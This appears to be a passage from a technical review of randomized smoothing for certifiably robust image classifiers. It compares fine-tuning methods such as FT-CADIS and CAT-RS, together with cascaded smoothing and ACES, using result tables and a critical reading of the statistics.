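With 100 images, each of these figures has a 95% margin of roughly 9 points, so the ranges for 68% and 74% at ε = 0.5 overlap widely. If both classifiers were tested on the same images, a paired comparison can be more precise because it removes the variation from drawing easy or hard images. The totals at ε = 0.5 show only a net gain of six images. If the search gained six and lost none, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided only about 3% of the time. If it gained 16 and lost 10, the difference could easily be due to chance.

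The six columns also all come from the same 100 images, so they are not independent confirmations. The CIFAR-10 experiment is better evidence that the search helps, because it used five times as many images and showed gains at three of the four radii.

Results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, show how much the outcome can vary between training runs. Hedayatnia and colleagues compared two versions of a one-step search with step size 0.1, one with no limit on the noise change and one with a limit of 0.1. If the limit applies to each noise value separately, as their algorithm describes, it has no effect on a single step of that size, so the two versions are the same method. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.25, certified accuracy was 95.4% without the limit and 94.0% with it. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 94.2%, between the two, so the one-step search has no clear advantage on MNIST.

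They also report that the search increased the ACR on CIFAR-10 at every noise level, for example from 1.055 to 1.122 at σ = 0.5. These values are too high for the standard definition of ACR and match the published curves only if the average leaves out misclassified images. Multiplying them by clean accuracy gives standard values of about 0.77 and 0.84, so the gain remains, but the reported values cannot be compared with ACR in other papers.

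Even the standard ACR can rise despite losses on hard images. Sun and colleagues found that several methods of training for smoothing raised ACR while lowering the vote share on these images. The loss of clean accuracy at σ = 0.25 and 1.0 suggests that the search for misleading noise may have a similar effect.

### Hallucinated images under their original labels

Both kinds of fine-tuning train the classifier on every denoised image with the original image's label. If the denoiser has turned a dog into a cat, fine-tuning trains the classifier to label that cat "dog". Jang and colleagues argue that this forces the classifier to memorise a false association, which harms its accuracy on new images.

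The harm is avoidable in theory. With unlimited data, a classifier that minimised the ordinary loss would learn how often each kind of denoised image comes from each class. If nine in ten denoised images that look like a certain cat came from photographs of cats, it would give "cat" a confidence of 0.9 and still vote for it. But a large network with a limited training set can learn to recognise a particular photograph by its background and recall its label, which does not help on test images.

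The search for misleading noise makes the problem worse. Noise that causes the denoiser to produce an image of another class will raise the loss, and the search cannot distinguish such an image from a blurred one that still shows the right class. In the example images from Hedayatnia and colleagues, larger steps produce severe distortions, and ten steps distort the image more than one step does. They recommend a step small enough to leave the content of the image largely unchanged. But the same step size applies to every training image, and some images lose their class more easily than others.

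Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT with their own adversarial loss, which they normally apply only to training images whose denoised copies are all classified correctly. When they removed this restriction on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, clean accuracy fell from 48.1% to 11.2%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. They attribute the failure to adversarial images that had lost their original content.

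The failure may also come partly from the design of the adversarial loss. This loss pulls predictions towards the classifier's own average prediction instead of the true label, so a constant answer satisfies it perfectly. Without the restriction, certified accuracy was still 10.2% at radius 1.5, almost as high as at radius 0, and the ACR was 0.374. A classifier that gave every image the same label would score 10% at every radius up to the maximum certifiable radius, with an ACR of about 0.38. The failure would then be weaker evidence about the effect of false labels in ordinary fine-tuning.

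The evidence against using hallucinated images in the ordinary loss is weaker. When Jang and colleagues allowed them in that loss but kept the restriction on the adversarial loss, clean accuracy rose from 48.1% to 52.4%. Certified accuracy at radius 1.5 fell from 23.7% to 21.9%, a difference of 18 of the 1,000 test images. If using hallucinated images in the ordinary loss does harm, it reduces certified accuracy at large radii, not clean accuracy.

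Leaving out hallucinated images would avoid the false labels. But these images are hard to distinguish from blurred ones that still show the right class, because the classifier may mislabel both before fine-tuning.

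## Using confidence to choose the images for fine-tuning

A classifier's predictions offer a rough way to tell blurred images from hallucinated ones. If it assigns a denoised image to the right class, the image probably still shows that class. Jang and colleagues used this idea in a fine-tuning method called FT-CADIS (Fine-Tuning with Confidence-Aware Denoised Image Selection). It is based on CAT-RS (Confidence-Aware Training for Randomized Smoothing), which some of the same researchers developed to train a network from scratch on noisy images, without a denoiser.

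### CAT-RS: a different target for each image

Ordinary training on noisy images pushes the network to label every noisy copy of every image correctly. Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, argue that this is too demanding for hard images and not demanding enough for easy ones. Noise may completely hide a small object in some copies, which the network can then label correctly only by memorising them. Random noise rarely causes a mistake on an easy image, so the network hardly ever trains on the noisy copies it would misclassify.

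CAT-RS therefore adjusts the training of each image to the share of its noisy copies that the network already labels correctly:

1. Draw M noisy copies of the image, usually four, and compute p̂, the share that the network labels correctly.
2. Draw a random whole number K from the binomial distribution with M trials and success probability p̂. This is how many correct copies a fresh set of M might contain if the true share were p̂.
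3. Train on the K copies with the lowest losses and ignore the others. If K is 0, train on the single easiest copy.
4. If K = M, also search near each noise sample for the noise that most disturbs the prediction, and train on the worst one found.

If the network labels three of four copies correctly, K is 3 on average, so training usually leaves out the hardest copy. But there is a 32% chance that K is 4, and then the network trains on all four copies and on the worst-case noise.

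On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, CAT-RS certified 19.3% of images at radius 2.0, compared with 6.6% for the same ResNet-110 with ordinary noise training. Clean accuracy fell from 47.1% to 43.2%. Most of the gain probably comes from adversarial training itself, because SmoothAdv, an earlier method that uses adversarial examples for every image, certified 18.4% with a clean accuracy of 43.7%.

CAT-RS works poorly at the start of training. An untrained network labels about one noisy ImageNet copy in a thousand correctly, so p̂ is nearly always 0 and training uses only the easiest copy of each image. The network then learns slowly, which keeps p̂ low. On ImageNet, the harder dataset, Jeong and colleagues needed a pretrained network to avoid this. They drew K from the success rate of another classifier, which they had already trained on lighter noise.

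Jang and colleagues blame this low success rate for the poor accuracy of CAT-RS on ImageNet, where its clean accuracy is only 44%. This is plausible, but the 44% is not evidence for it, because ordinary training on noise gave the same clean accuracy at σ = 1.0, the only noise level at which Jeong and colleagues tested ImageNet. CAT-RS also raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 19% to 27% compared with ordinary training. The heavy noise and the small network, a ResNet-50, are enough to explain the 44%.

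### FT-CADIS: keeping the copies with the right label

FT-CADIS starts from a classifier that already recognises clean photographs, so its answers carry information from the first iteration. For each training image with true label y, the program does the following:

1. Add noise to the image M times and denoise each noisy copy in one step, as in DDS.
2. Run the current classifier on the M denoised copies and keep those whose top class is y.
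3. If no copy qualifies, keep the one with the highest score for y.
4. Compute the classification loss on the kept copies.
5. If all M copies qualified in step 2, search around each for a small change that disturbs the prediction, and add a loss for the worst result.
6. Update the classifier. The next time this image comes up, draw new noise and select again.

Step 3 solves a smaller version of the cold-start problem. Early in fine-tuning, covariate shift makes the classifier mislabel all the copies of some images, and without this step those images would contribute nothing. Because the copies are selected again each time, a blurred but valid copy that was excluded earlier can be included once the classifier has learned to recognize blurred images.

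The loss in step 4 is the selective cross-entropy loss:

L_SCE = (1/M) Σ −log F_y(x̂), summed over the kept copies x̂,

where F_y is the class confidence in the true label. The sum is divided by M, not by the number of kept copies, so an image with one kept copy out of four has less influence than an image with four.

Step 5 uses the masked adversarial loss:

L_MAdv = max over i and x̂′ of KL( ŷ ‖ F(x̂′) ), with ‖x̂′ − x̂_i‖ ≤ r,

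and is zero unless all M copies qualified. The target ŷ is the average of the classifier's class confidences over the M copies. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ ŷ_c log(ŷ_c / F_c), which is 0 when the prediction equals the target and grows as they move apart. The search starts from a denoised copy x̂_i and stays within a distance r of it. The full loss is L_SCE + λ · L_MAdv, and a larger λ gives more weight to robustness.

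This search takes place after denoising, so the error signal only has to pass through the classifier. In the search for misleading noise by Hedayatnia and colleagues, it also has to pass through the diffusion model. FT-CADIS avoids that extra computation, but it may train on altered images that the denoiser would never produce.

On CIFAR-10, Jang and colleagues used M = 4, four search steps and a λ of 1, 2 or 4 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. On ImageNet, they reduced computation by using M = 2 and a single search step.

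### One training image with four copies

Suppose the image shows a dog and M = 4. The table gives made-up class confidences for the four denoised copies.

| Copy | "Dog" | "Cat" | Kept? | Loss for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | Yes | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Yes | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Yes | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.48 | No | 0.80 |

The selective loss is (0.22 + 0.60 + 0.92)/4 = 0.43. Ordinary fine-tuning would include copy 4 and give a loss of 0.63. The adversarial loss is zero because copy 4 failed.

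Some epochs later, the same image comes up with new noise, and the classifier gives "dog" confidences of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, with the rest going to "cat". All four copies qualify, and the selective loss is 0.30. The target ŷ is the average, 0.75 for "dog" and 0.25 for "cat". Suppose that the search can push the last copy from 0.60 down to 0.35. Its divergence from the target is then

0.75 × log(0.75/0.35) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.65) = 0.33.

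If this is the largest of the four divergences, the total loss with λ = 2 is 0.30 + 2 × 0.33, or about 0.96, and the adversarial part is now larger than the ordinary part.

The copy at 0.90 is already above the average used as the target, so moving it further from the target raises the classifier's confidence in "dog". If that gave the largest divergence, the adversarial loss would have the side effect of training the classifier to be less confident in a correct answer.

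### The top prediction as a test for hallucination

Despite its name, the method keeps a copy if the true label ranks first among the classes, with no threshold on confidence. In the example, copy 4 has a higher confidence in "dog" than copy 3, but the program drops copy 4 and keeps copy 3 because "dog" ranks first only in copy 3. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a copy could in principle qualify with very low confidence in the true label, as long as every other class scored lower.

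The rule also needs the true label, so it works only on training images. Methods that use confidence at test time, when the label is unknown, have to rely on other quantities, such as the vote share.

The test may keep a hallucinated copy under its old label because the classifier recognises the background. It may also reject a valid copy that is hard to classify, such as a blurred dog in an unusual pose, even though such copies are the most useful for training. The adversarial loss favours easy images even more strongly because all four copies must qualify. If the classifier labels 90% of an image's copies correctly, all four qualify 66% of the time. At 50%, they qualify only 6% of the time, so images close to losing the vote get almost no adversarial training.

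Step 3 keeps at least one copy of every image in training, even if all of them are hallucinated. At least a quarter of the copies remain when there are four per image, and at least half remain on ImageNet, where there are two. The ImageNet results therefore come from a mild form of selection. If both copies of an ImageNet photograph have turned into another animal, the classifier still trains on one of them under the original label.

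Jeong and Shin use an actual confidence threshold, but they fine-tune the denoiser and leave the classifier fixed. They drop a denoised copy from the main loss only if the classifier gives it a wrong label with confidence above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, copy 4 in the example would have stayed, since the classifier's confidence in "cat" is 0.48.

Another loss applies to confident mistakes, where two noisy copies of an image both get the same wrong label. It leaves one prediction alone and pushes the other towards a uniform distribution over the classes. When the smoothed classifier cannot classify an image correctly, it should then spread its votes across the classes instead of concentrating them on a wrong one.

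On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, this raised clean accuracy from 48.6% to 52.6% and certified accuracy at ε = 1.0 from 21.9% to 24.9%. So a rule that spares uncertain copies can improve both, although the experiment doesn't show whether this also holds when fine-tuning the classifier. Tuning the denoiser also takes a lot of compute. Jang and colleagues list 32 GPU-days for it on ImageNet, compared with 8.4 for FT-CADIS at σ = 0.5.

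### Updating one per cent of the weights

On CIFAR-10, FT-CADIS updates the whole classifier. On ImageNet, Jang and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a technique first developed for language models. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it in the form of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA, where W₀ is d × k, B is d × r and A is r × k.

They set r = 4 and added such pairs to the query and value projection matrices in each attention layer of a ViT-B/16 transformer. Each projection matrix has 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000 weights, while its pair of thin matrices has only 6,144. B is initially zero, so the classifier is unchanged when fine-tuning begins.

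The final classification layer also stays trainable and contains most of the trainable weights. In a standard ViT-B/16 with 12 attention layers, the LoRA pairs have about 147,000 weights in total, and the classification layer for 1,000 classes has about 769,000. Together they make up the 0.9 million trainable weights that Jang and colleagues report, about 1% of the classifier's 87 million.

LoRA reduces robustness only slightly. At σ = 0.5, the ACR was 1.001 with LoRA and 1.013 when every weight could change. LoRA cut the time from 11.2 to 8.4 GPU-days, a smaller reduction than in the number of trainable weights, because the program still has to denoise every copy and run the whole classifier.

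### Results on ImageNet

The classifier in these experiments was trained on two billion captioned images and then on labelled photographs. The table compares it with two classifiers that DDS uses without fine-tuning. All three systems use the same diffusion model and 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

| σ | Classifier | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | BEiT-Large, untuned | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
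| 0.25 | CLIP transformer, untuned | 78.8% | 61.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | ViT-B/16 with FT-CADIS | 81.1% | 71.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | BEiT-Large, untuned | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% |
| 0.50 | CLIP transformer, untuned | 65.8% | 52.2% | 38.6% | 23.6% | 0% |
| 0.50 | ViT-B/16 with FT-CADIS | 77.0% | 69.3% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 0% |
| 1.00 | BEiT-Large, untuned | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% |
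| 1.00 | CLIP transformer, untuned | 30.6% | 25.8% | 20.6% | 17.0% | 12.6% |
| 1.00 | ViT-B/16 with FT-CADIS | 66.2% | 60.7% | 54.0% | 46.4% | 39.4% |

At ε = 2.0, FT-CADIS certifies 39.4% of images, while Carlini and colleagues report 29.5% for DDS. Each system was tested on 1,000 images, so chance could account for only about four points of the 9.9-point difference. At ε = 0.5, FT-CADIS certifies 71.9% and DDS 71.1%, a difference well within sampling error.

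FT-CADIS's lead at the middle radii depends on which DDS results it is compared with. Against the DDS rerun by Xiao and colleagues, which also used BEiT-Large, FT-CADIS is 2.1 points behind at ε = 0.5, 0.3 points ahead at 1.0 and 0.6 points behind at 1.5, all within sampling error. It remains clearly ahead only at ε = 2.0, with 39.4% against 31.0%. DensePure, which Jang and colleagues leave out of their comparison, reached 42.2% at that radius, but it used 400 diffusion calls for each noisy copy instead of one.

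Matching BEiT-Large is still an achievement for a classifier less than a third of its size. Jang and colleagues do not report ImageNet results for the same classifier before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much FT-CADIS contributed. They list an ACR of 0.896 for DDS at σ = 0.5 without naming the classifier. It is probably BEiT-Large, whose published accuracies imply an ACR of about 0.93, whereas the CLIP transformer has 0.703.

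The CLIP transformer is the closest available stand-in, with the same ViT-B/16 design but different weights and an input size of 224×224 pixels instead of 384×384. Its certified accuracy without fine-tuning was 12.6% at ε = 2.0, so the improvement from fine-tuning could be much larger than the ten-point gain over BEiT-Large suggests.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing images, because Jang and colleagues report no ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet. Hedayatnia and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning of a version of BEiT, also with 87 million parameters, raised its certified accuracy at ε = 2.0 from 30% to 39%, the same level as FT-CADIS. The 39% is imprecise because it comes from only 100 test images, but it is quite possible that ordinary fine-tuning would have achieved most of the gain.

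### What each component does on CIFAR-10

The comparison on CIFAR-10 is fairer because Jang and colleagues used the same ViT and denoiser as Carlini and colleagues. Both groups certified the full test set with 100,000 noisy copies per image. Each certified accuracy is again the highest across the noise levels.

| Fine-tuning of the ViT | ε = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | Clean, σ = 0.25 | Clean, σ = 0.5 |
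|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% | 91.2% | 81.5% |
| FT-CADIS | 80.3% | 68.4% | 54.5% | 39.9% | 88.7% | 74.9% |

FT-CADIS certifies more images at every radius, with the largest gain, 5.8 points, at ε = 0.75, but its clean accuracy is lower. At σ = 0.5, its clean accuracy is even below the untuned classifier's 77.0%.

Jang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using shorter training and 1,000 test images at σ = 1.0. ACR is the area under the curve of certified accuracy, and the last column gives an estimate of how much of that area comes from large radii (above 1.5).

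| Version, σ = 1.0 | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | ACR from radii above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.633 | 54.4% | 39.3% | 28.1% | 17.3% | 0.12 |
| FT-CADIS, all copies in the cross-entropy loss | 0.726 | 52.4% | 40.4% | 31.2% | 21.9% | 0.19 |
| FT-CADIS in full | 0.784 | 48.1% | 40.6% | 32.5% | 23.7% | 0.24 |
| FT-CADIS, adversarial loss on every image | 0.374 | 11.2% | 10.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% | 0.22 |

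Adding the adversarial loss to ordinary fine-tuning, on the condition that all four copies qualify, accounts for 0.093 of the total ACR gain of 0.151. It raises certified accuracy at radius 1.5 by 4.6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2 points. Without the condition, the classifier collapses to an ACR of 0.374, about what it would get by always giving the same answer. This adversarial loss therefore needs the condition, whatever the exact cause of the collapse.

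Leaving the mislabelled copies out of the cross-entropy loss raises ACR by the remaining 0.058. Nearly all of that, about 0.054, comes from radii above 1.5, so selection mostly enlarges the radius of images that the classifier could already certify comfortably. Sun and colleagues say ACR overvalues this kind of gain. Selection also lowers certified accuracy at radius 0 by 4.3 points, or 43 of the 1,000 images.

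This drop in clean accuracy is hard to reconcile with the theory behind the method. If the discarded copies were mainly hallucinated and their false labels harmed accuracy on new images, discarding them should have raised clean accuracy. The drop suggests that many of them still carried useful information about the class. When only 40% of an image's copies are classified correctly, the classifier needs to learn to classify the rest correctly, and the selection removes the training that would help it do so.

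The table does not include selection without any adversarial loss, so the experiments do not show whether choosing images helps on its own.

The untuned classifier is poor at selecting which copies to keep. When Jang and colleagues made the selection only once, at the start, the ACR at σ = 1.0 was 0.626, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. Updating the selection at every iteration raised it to 0.783. The gains were smaller at the other noise levels, from 0.765 to 0.806 at σ = 0.5 and from 0.632 to 0.642 at σ = 0.25. As the classifier improves, more images have all their copies labelled correctly, so the adversarial loss applies more often, which may explain much of the benefit.

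The details of the adversarial loss matter less. At σ = 0.5, replacing the average prediction ŷ with the true label lowered the ACR only from 0.806 to 0.802. Averaging the loss over the copies instead of taking the worst one gave an ACR of 0.792. This raised clean accuracy from 72.2% to 74.9% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 25.9% to 23.4%.

Increasing λ also trades clean accuracy for robustness, and does so more steeply. Between λ = 0.5 and λ = 8, clean accuracy at σ = 0.5 dropped from 75.7% to 68.6%, while certified accuracy at radius 1.5 rose from 22.8% to 28.5%. ACR increased throughout, so tuning λ for ACR alone would keep lowering clean accuracy.

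The number of copies, M, has a similar effect. With M = 1, step 3 always returns the only copy, so the cross-entropy loss discards nothing. The ACR at σ = 0.5 was already 0.773 in this case, and it rose to 0.806 with four copies and 0.817 with eight. We cannot attribute this rise to selection alone, because more copies not only strengthen the selection but also expose the classifier to more noise samples per image and make the condition for the adversarial loss stricter.

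### Later methods that keep the hard images

Two methods from 2025 fine-tune without filtering out mislabelled images. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) fine-tunes a pretrained network on noisy images, separately for each noise level. Its loss has one term for the true label, one for agreement between two noisy copies of the same image, and one that rewards confident predictions, but it doesn't use confidence to choose images.

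Searching for misleading noise means training on the noisy copies that are hardest for the classifier, which FT-CADIS would tend to discard. Hedayatnia and colleagues don't include FT-CADIS in their tables, but both groups tested a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

| ResNet-110, σ = 0.5 | Source | Radius 0 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDS | Jang and colleagues | 75.0% | 30.9% |
| FT-CADIS | Jang and colleagues | 68.8% | 38.3% |
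| DDS, untuned | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 62.0% | 23.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 72.8% | 42.8% |
| Fine-tuning on misleading noise | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 75.2% | 46.6% |

Jang and colleagues do not say whether the network in their DDS row had been fine-tuned. It may have been, because its clean accuracy of 75.0% is 13 points above that of Hedayatnia and colleagues' untuned network and close to that of their fine-tuned networks. If so, the gain of 7.4 points at ε = 1.0 would be over ordinary fine-tuning.

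Training on the hardest copies did better than FT-CADIS at both radii. Its lead of 8.3 points at ε = 1.0 is too large for sampling error to explain, even though one group tested 500 images and the other 1,000. But Hedayatnia and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning, which used neither selection nor an adversarial search, also scored higher than FT-CADIS. So differences in the starting network and the training recipe seem to matter at least as much as the choice of images.

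## Using confidence at test time to choose the noise level or the model

At test time, a system can measure how consistent or confident its predictions are and use the result to set the noise level for each image or choose the network that classifies it. It cannot sort images by their true labels, as FT-CADIS does during training, because those labels are unknown. Choosing the noise level or network for each image could ease the main trade-off of randomized smoothing, in which heavier noise allows larger radii but lowers clean accuracy. But an attacker who changes the image also changes the measurement, so the choice needs its own certificate.

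### Why one noise level does not suit every image

The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), and the vote share p falls as σ rises, at a rate that depends on the image. Suppose a photograph of a large ship keeps vote shares of 0.999, 0.99 and 0.95 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Its radii are 0.77, 1.16 and 1.64, so σ = 1.0 gives the largest radius. A small bird in a tree might have vote shares of 0.98, 0.75 and 0.40. Its radii are 0.51 and 0.34 at the two lower noise levels, and it has no certificate at σ = 1.0.

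For each CIFAR-10 training image, Jeong and Shin found the smallest noise level σ at which the correct class loses its majority. The values differ widely, and ships tolerate much more noise than other classes. They suggest that the ocean background helps. If so, an image's best σ depends on its background as well as on how clearly it shows the object.

### Why the choice itself needs a certificate

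If a rule certifies the image at every σ and returns the label with the largest radius, that radius is not a valid certificate for the rule. Suppose that σ = 0.25 gives "cat" with a radius of 0.50 and σ = 1.0 gives "dog" with a radius of 0.40. The rule returns "cat" and reports 0.50. The proof by Cohen and colleagues implies that a change of length d to the image can lower σΦ⁻¹(p) for one class by up to d and raise it for another class by up to d. After a change of just over 0.05, "cat" could have a radius below 0.45 and "dog" one above 0.45, and the rule would return "dog". Both original certificates are valid, but each applies to one fixed noise level, and an attacker can change which level the rule selects.

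The same problem affects any rule that sets σ from the image. Jeong and Shin point to an earlier proof that choosing σ freely for each input gives no valid certificate under the usual test procedure. Some methods avoid this by drawing a region around each test image, fixing σ inside it and storing the region for later use. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* notes that the answer for one image then depends on which images came before, and that the program cannot process images in parallel.

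### Choosing between a standard network and a smoothed one

The simplest certified choice is between two networks. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, combine a standard network, which is accurate but has no guarantee, with a smoothed one. Their system, ACES, sends an image to the smoothed network when that network's class confidences on noisy copies are concentrated on few classes. The measure is entropy, −Σ F_c log F_c, scaled so that 0 means complete confidence in one class and 1 means equal confidence in all of them. Certification works as follows:

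1. Draw noisy copies of the image and run the base network of the smoothed classifier on each. Record the top class, and record whether the entropy is at most a threshold θ.
2. Apply CERTIFY's two rounds of sampling to both the label and the answer to the entropy test, to get a lower bound on the share of each. Each bound may fail with probability α/2.
3. If most copies pass the entropy test and both bounds exceed one half, return the leading label with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the smaller bound.
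4. If most copies fail the test and the bound on their share is at least one half, return the standard network's label for the original image, with a radius of 0.
5. If the entropy test has no clear majority, return a label only if both networks agree on it, again with a radius of 0. Otherwise abstain.

The entropy test is a yes-or-no classifier, so the theorem for smoothed classifiers also applies to its majority vote. Suppose σ = 0.5, and the lower bounds are 0.99 for the share of noisy copies classified as "dog" and 0.90 for the share that pass the test. The radius would be 1.16 for the label alone, but it is 0.64 for the choice of network, so ACES certifies 0.64. An attacker who makes a larger change might cause enough copies to fail the test that ACES sends the image to the standard network, which has no protection.

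Horváth and colleagues also tried a separate network as the selector, but the entropy test worked better. It needs little extra computation because both votes use the same network outputs, and an operator can change θ without running either network again. The table gives results on 500 ImageNet images at σ = 0.5, with a noise-trained ResNet-50 as the smoothed network and EfficientNet-B7 as the standard one.

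| θ | Clean accuracy | Images certifiably sent to the smoothed network | ε = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 83.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 45.0% | 32.6% | 28.2% | 23.0% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 63.8% | 41.2% | 35.8% | 30.0% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 78.0% | 44.4% | 39.2% | 32.8% |
| 1.0 | 57.2% | 100% | 48.8% | 42.2% | 34.6% |

At θ = 0.1, ACES has a clean accuracy only 3.4 points lower than the standard network's and still certifies two thirds of the images that the smoothed network can certify at ε = 1.0. Low entropy is a good sign that an image can be certified. For 31.8% of images, ACES's choice to use the smoothed network holds for perturbations up to a radius of 1.0, and nearly nine in ten of these images also receive a correct label certified to that radius.

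However, the 80.0% and the 28.2% measure very different kinds of accuracy. More than half the images have no certificate at this setting, and most of the correct answers on those images come from a network that an attacker can fool with a tiny change. ACES raises accuracy on unattacked images but leaves the smoothed network's robustness unchanged or slightly lower, so it doesn't help someone who expects every image to come from an attacker.

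### Starting with heavy noise and moving down

Jeong and Shin choose between noise levels instead, so every answer comes from a smoothed classifier. DDS makes this convenient because one diffusion model can denoise at any σ. They use the vote share, which they call smoothed confidence, as the test:

1. Run the smoothed classifier at the largest noise level, for example σ = 1.0.
2. If the leading label's vote share is above a threshold p₀, normally 0.5, return that label and stop.
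3. Otherwise repeat the test at the next smaller σ.
4. If no noise level gives a decisive vote, abstain.

They call the procedure cascaded smoothing. Its certificate has to cover two kinds of attack. An attacker could overturn the vote at the noise level that produced the answer, or could give a wrong label a majority at one of the larger noise levels, which would stop the procedure early. With p₀ = 0.5, the certified radius is the smallest of

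σ_k Φ⁻¹(p) and σ_j Φ⁻¹(1 − q_j,c), for every larger noise level σ_j and every other class c.

Here σ_k is the noise level at which the procedure stopped, p is a lower bound on the winner's vote share at σ_k, and q_j,c is an upper bound on the vote share of class c at σ_j. If an attack makes a larger noise level return the same label, the output does not change, so the formula ignores the winner's share at larger noise levels.

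Suppose the vote at σ = 1.0 is 45% "cat" and 40% "dog", with no majority, and the vote at σ = 0.5 is 95% "dog". The vote at σ = 0.5 would support a radius of 0.82. But "cat" is only 5 percentage points short of a majority at σ = 1.0, and a change of 0.13 to the input could make up the difference, so the certified radius is 0.13. If the vote at σ = 1.0 had instead been 40% "dog" and at most 10% for any other class, giving another class a majority would take a change of at least 1.28, and the radius would be the full 0.82. It therefore helps if a classifier that fails at high noise spreads its votes over many classes.

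The table compares cascaded smoothing, which uses σ = 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25, with smoothing at a single noise level. The experiments on both datasets use the CLIP transformer as the classifier and 10,000 noisy copies.

| Dataset | System | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | σ = 0.25 only | 89.5% | 59.8% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | σ = 1.0 only | 48.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | 11.8% |
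| CIFAR-10 | Cascade | 80.5% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 79.6% | 40.5% | 25.0% | 16.2% |
| ImageNet | σ = 0.25 only | 78.8% | 61.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | σ = 1.0 only | 30.6% | 25.8% | 20.6% | 17.0% |
| ImageNet | Cascade | 69.0% | 42.4% | 26.6% | 19.0% |
| ImageNet | Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 72.5% | 44.0% | 27.5% | 19.9% |

On ImageNet, the cascade more than doubles the clean accuracy of σ = 1.0 alone without losing certified accuracy at large radii. At small radii it does worse than σ = 0.25 alone, certifying 42.4% of images at ε = 0.5 compared with 61.4%. Much of this gap comes from the stopping rule. If the top class gets 60% of the votes at σ = 1.0, the cascade stops there and certifies a radius of 0.25, even if σ = 0.25 would have given that class 99.9% of the votes and a radius of 0.77.

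Raising p₀ does not solve this problem. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 increased clean accuracy from 81.1% to 83.9%, but certified accuracy at ε = 0.5 fell from 37.2% to 34.5%. With a higher threshold, more images move on to lighter noise, but a smaller perturbation can push a vote below the threshold, which shortens the radii of the images that stop early.

A higher threshold is more useful if a standard classifier handles the abstentions, much as in ACES. With that fallback, raising p₀ from 0.5 to 0.95 increased CIFAR-10 accuracy on unattacked images from 84.8% to 97.8% (the standard classifier gets 98.1%), but certified accuracy at ε = 0.5 dropped to 16.7%.

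Vote shares can also make a standard classifier more accurate on images that nobody has attacked, though the resulting predictions carry no certificate. Jeong and Shin used the cascade's vote shares to adjust the class confidences of their standard CIFAR-10 classifier, and tested it on images with noise, blur, fog and similar damage. Average accuracy rose from 93.4% to 95.0%, with the largest gain, from 83.7% to 90.9%, on images with Gaussian noise.

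### Fine-tuning the denoiser against confident mistakes

If a wrong label wins a majority at σ = 1.0, the cascade stops with that label without trying lower noise, which might have given the right one. Cascading therefore corrects some inputs whose votes are scattered at high noise, but it also adds confident mistakes. To reduce these mistakes, Jeong and Shin fine-tune the diffusion model and leave the classifier fixed.

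They call the loss that separates matching wrong predictions on two noisy copies the anti-consistency loss. Their main loss, which skips confident mistakes, is the Brier loss:

L_Brier = ‖ F(D(x + η)) − e_y ‖²,

where F is the list of class confidences and e_y is the ideal list, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The Brier loss puts less pressure on predictions that are already good than the usual log loss does. With two classes, raising confidence in the right one from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the log loss by 0.095 but the Brier loss by only 0.020. Under heavy noise a confidence near 1 is often unrealistic, and a vote counts the same at 0.90 as at 0.99. In a CIFAR-10 cascade without the anti-consistency loss, the Brier loss raised certified accuracy at ε = 1.0 from 21.7% to 26.8%, while the log loss reached only 22.2%.

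The table divides the cascade's failures on CIFAR-10 into images without a decisive vote and images with a decisive vote for a wrong label.

| System | No decisive vote | Decisive but wrong | Clean accuracy | ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1.0 only | 43.8% | 7.6% | 48.6% | 21.9% |
| Cascade | 5.0% | 14.5% | 80.5% | 21.7% |
| Cascade, anti-consistency loss | 4.7% | 11.4% | 83.9% | 19.8% |
| Cascade, both losses | 3.6% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 25.0% |

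On its own, the anti-consistency loss cuts confident mistakes from 14.5% to 11.4% of images, as intended, and gives the highest clean accuracy. But the version that Jeong and Shin recommend adds the Brier loss, and it makes more confident mistakes than the cascade without fine-tuning. This version has lower clean accuracy but does better at large radii, because the Brier loss makes correct votes more decisive. The Brier loss also seems to make some wrong votes more decisive.

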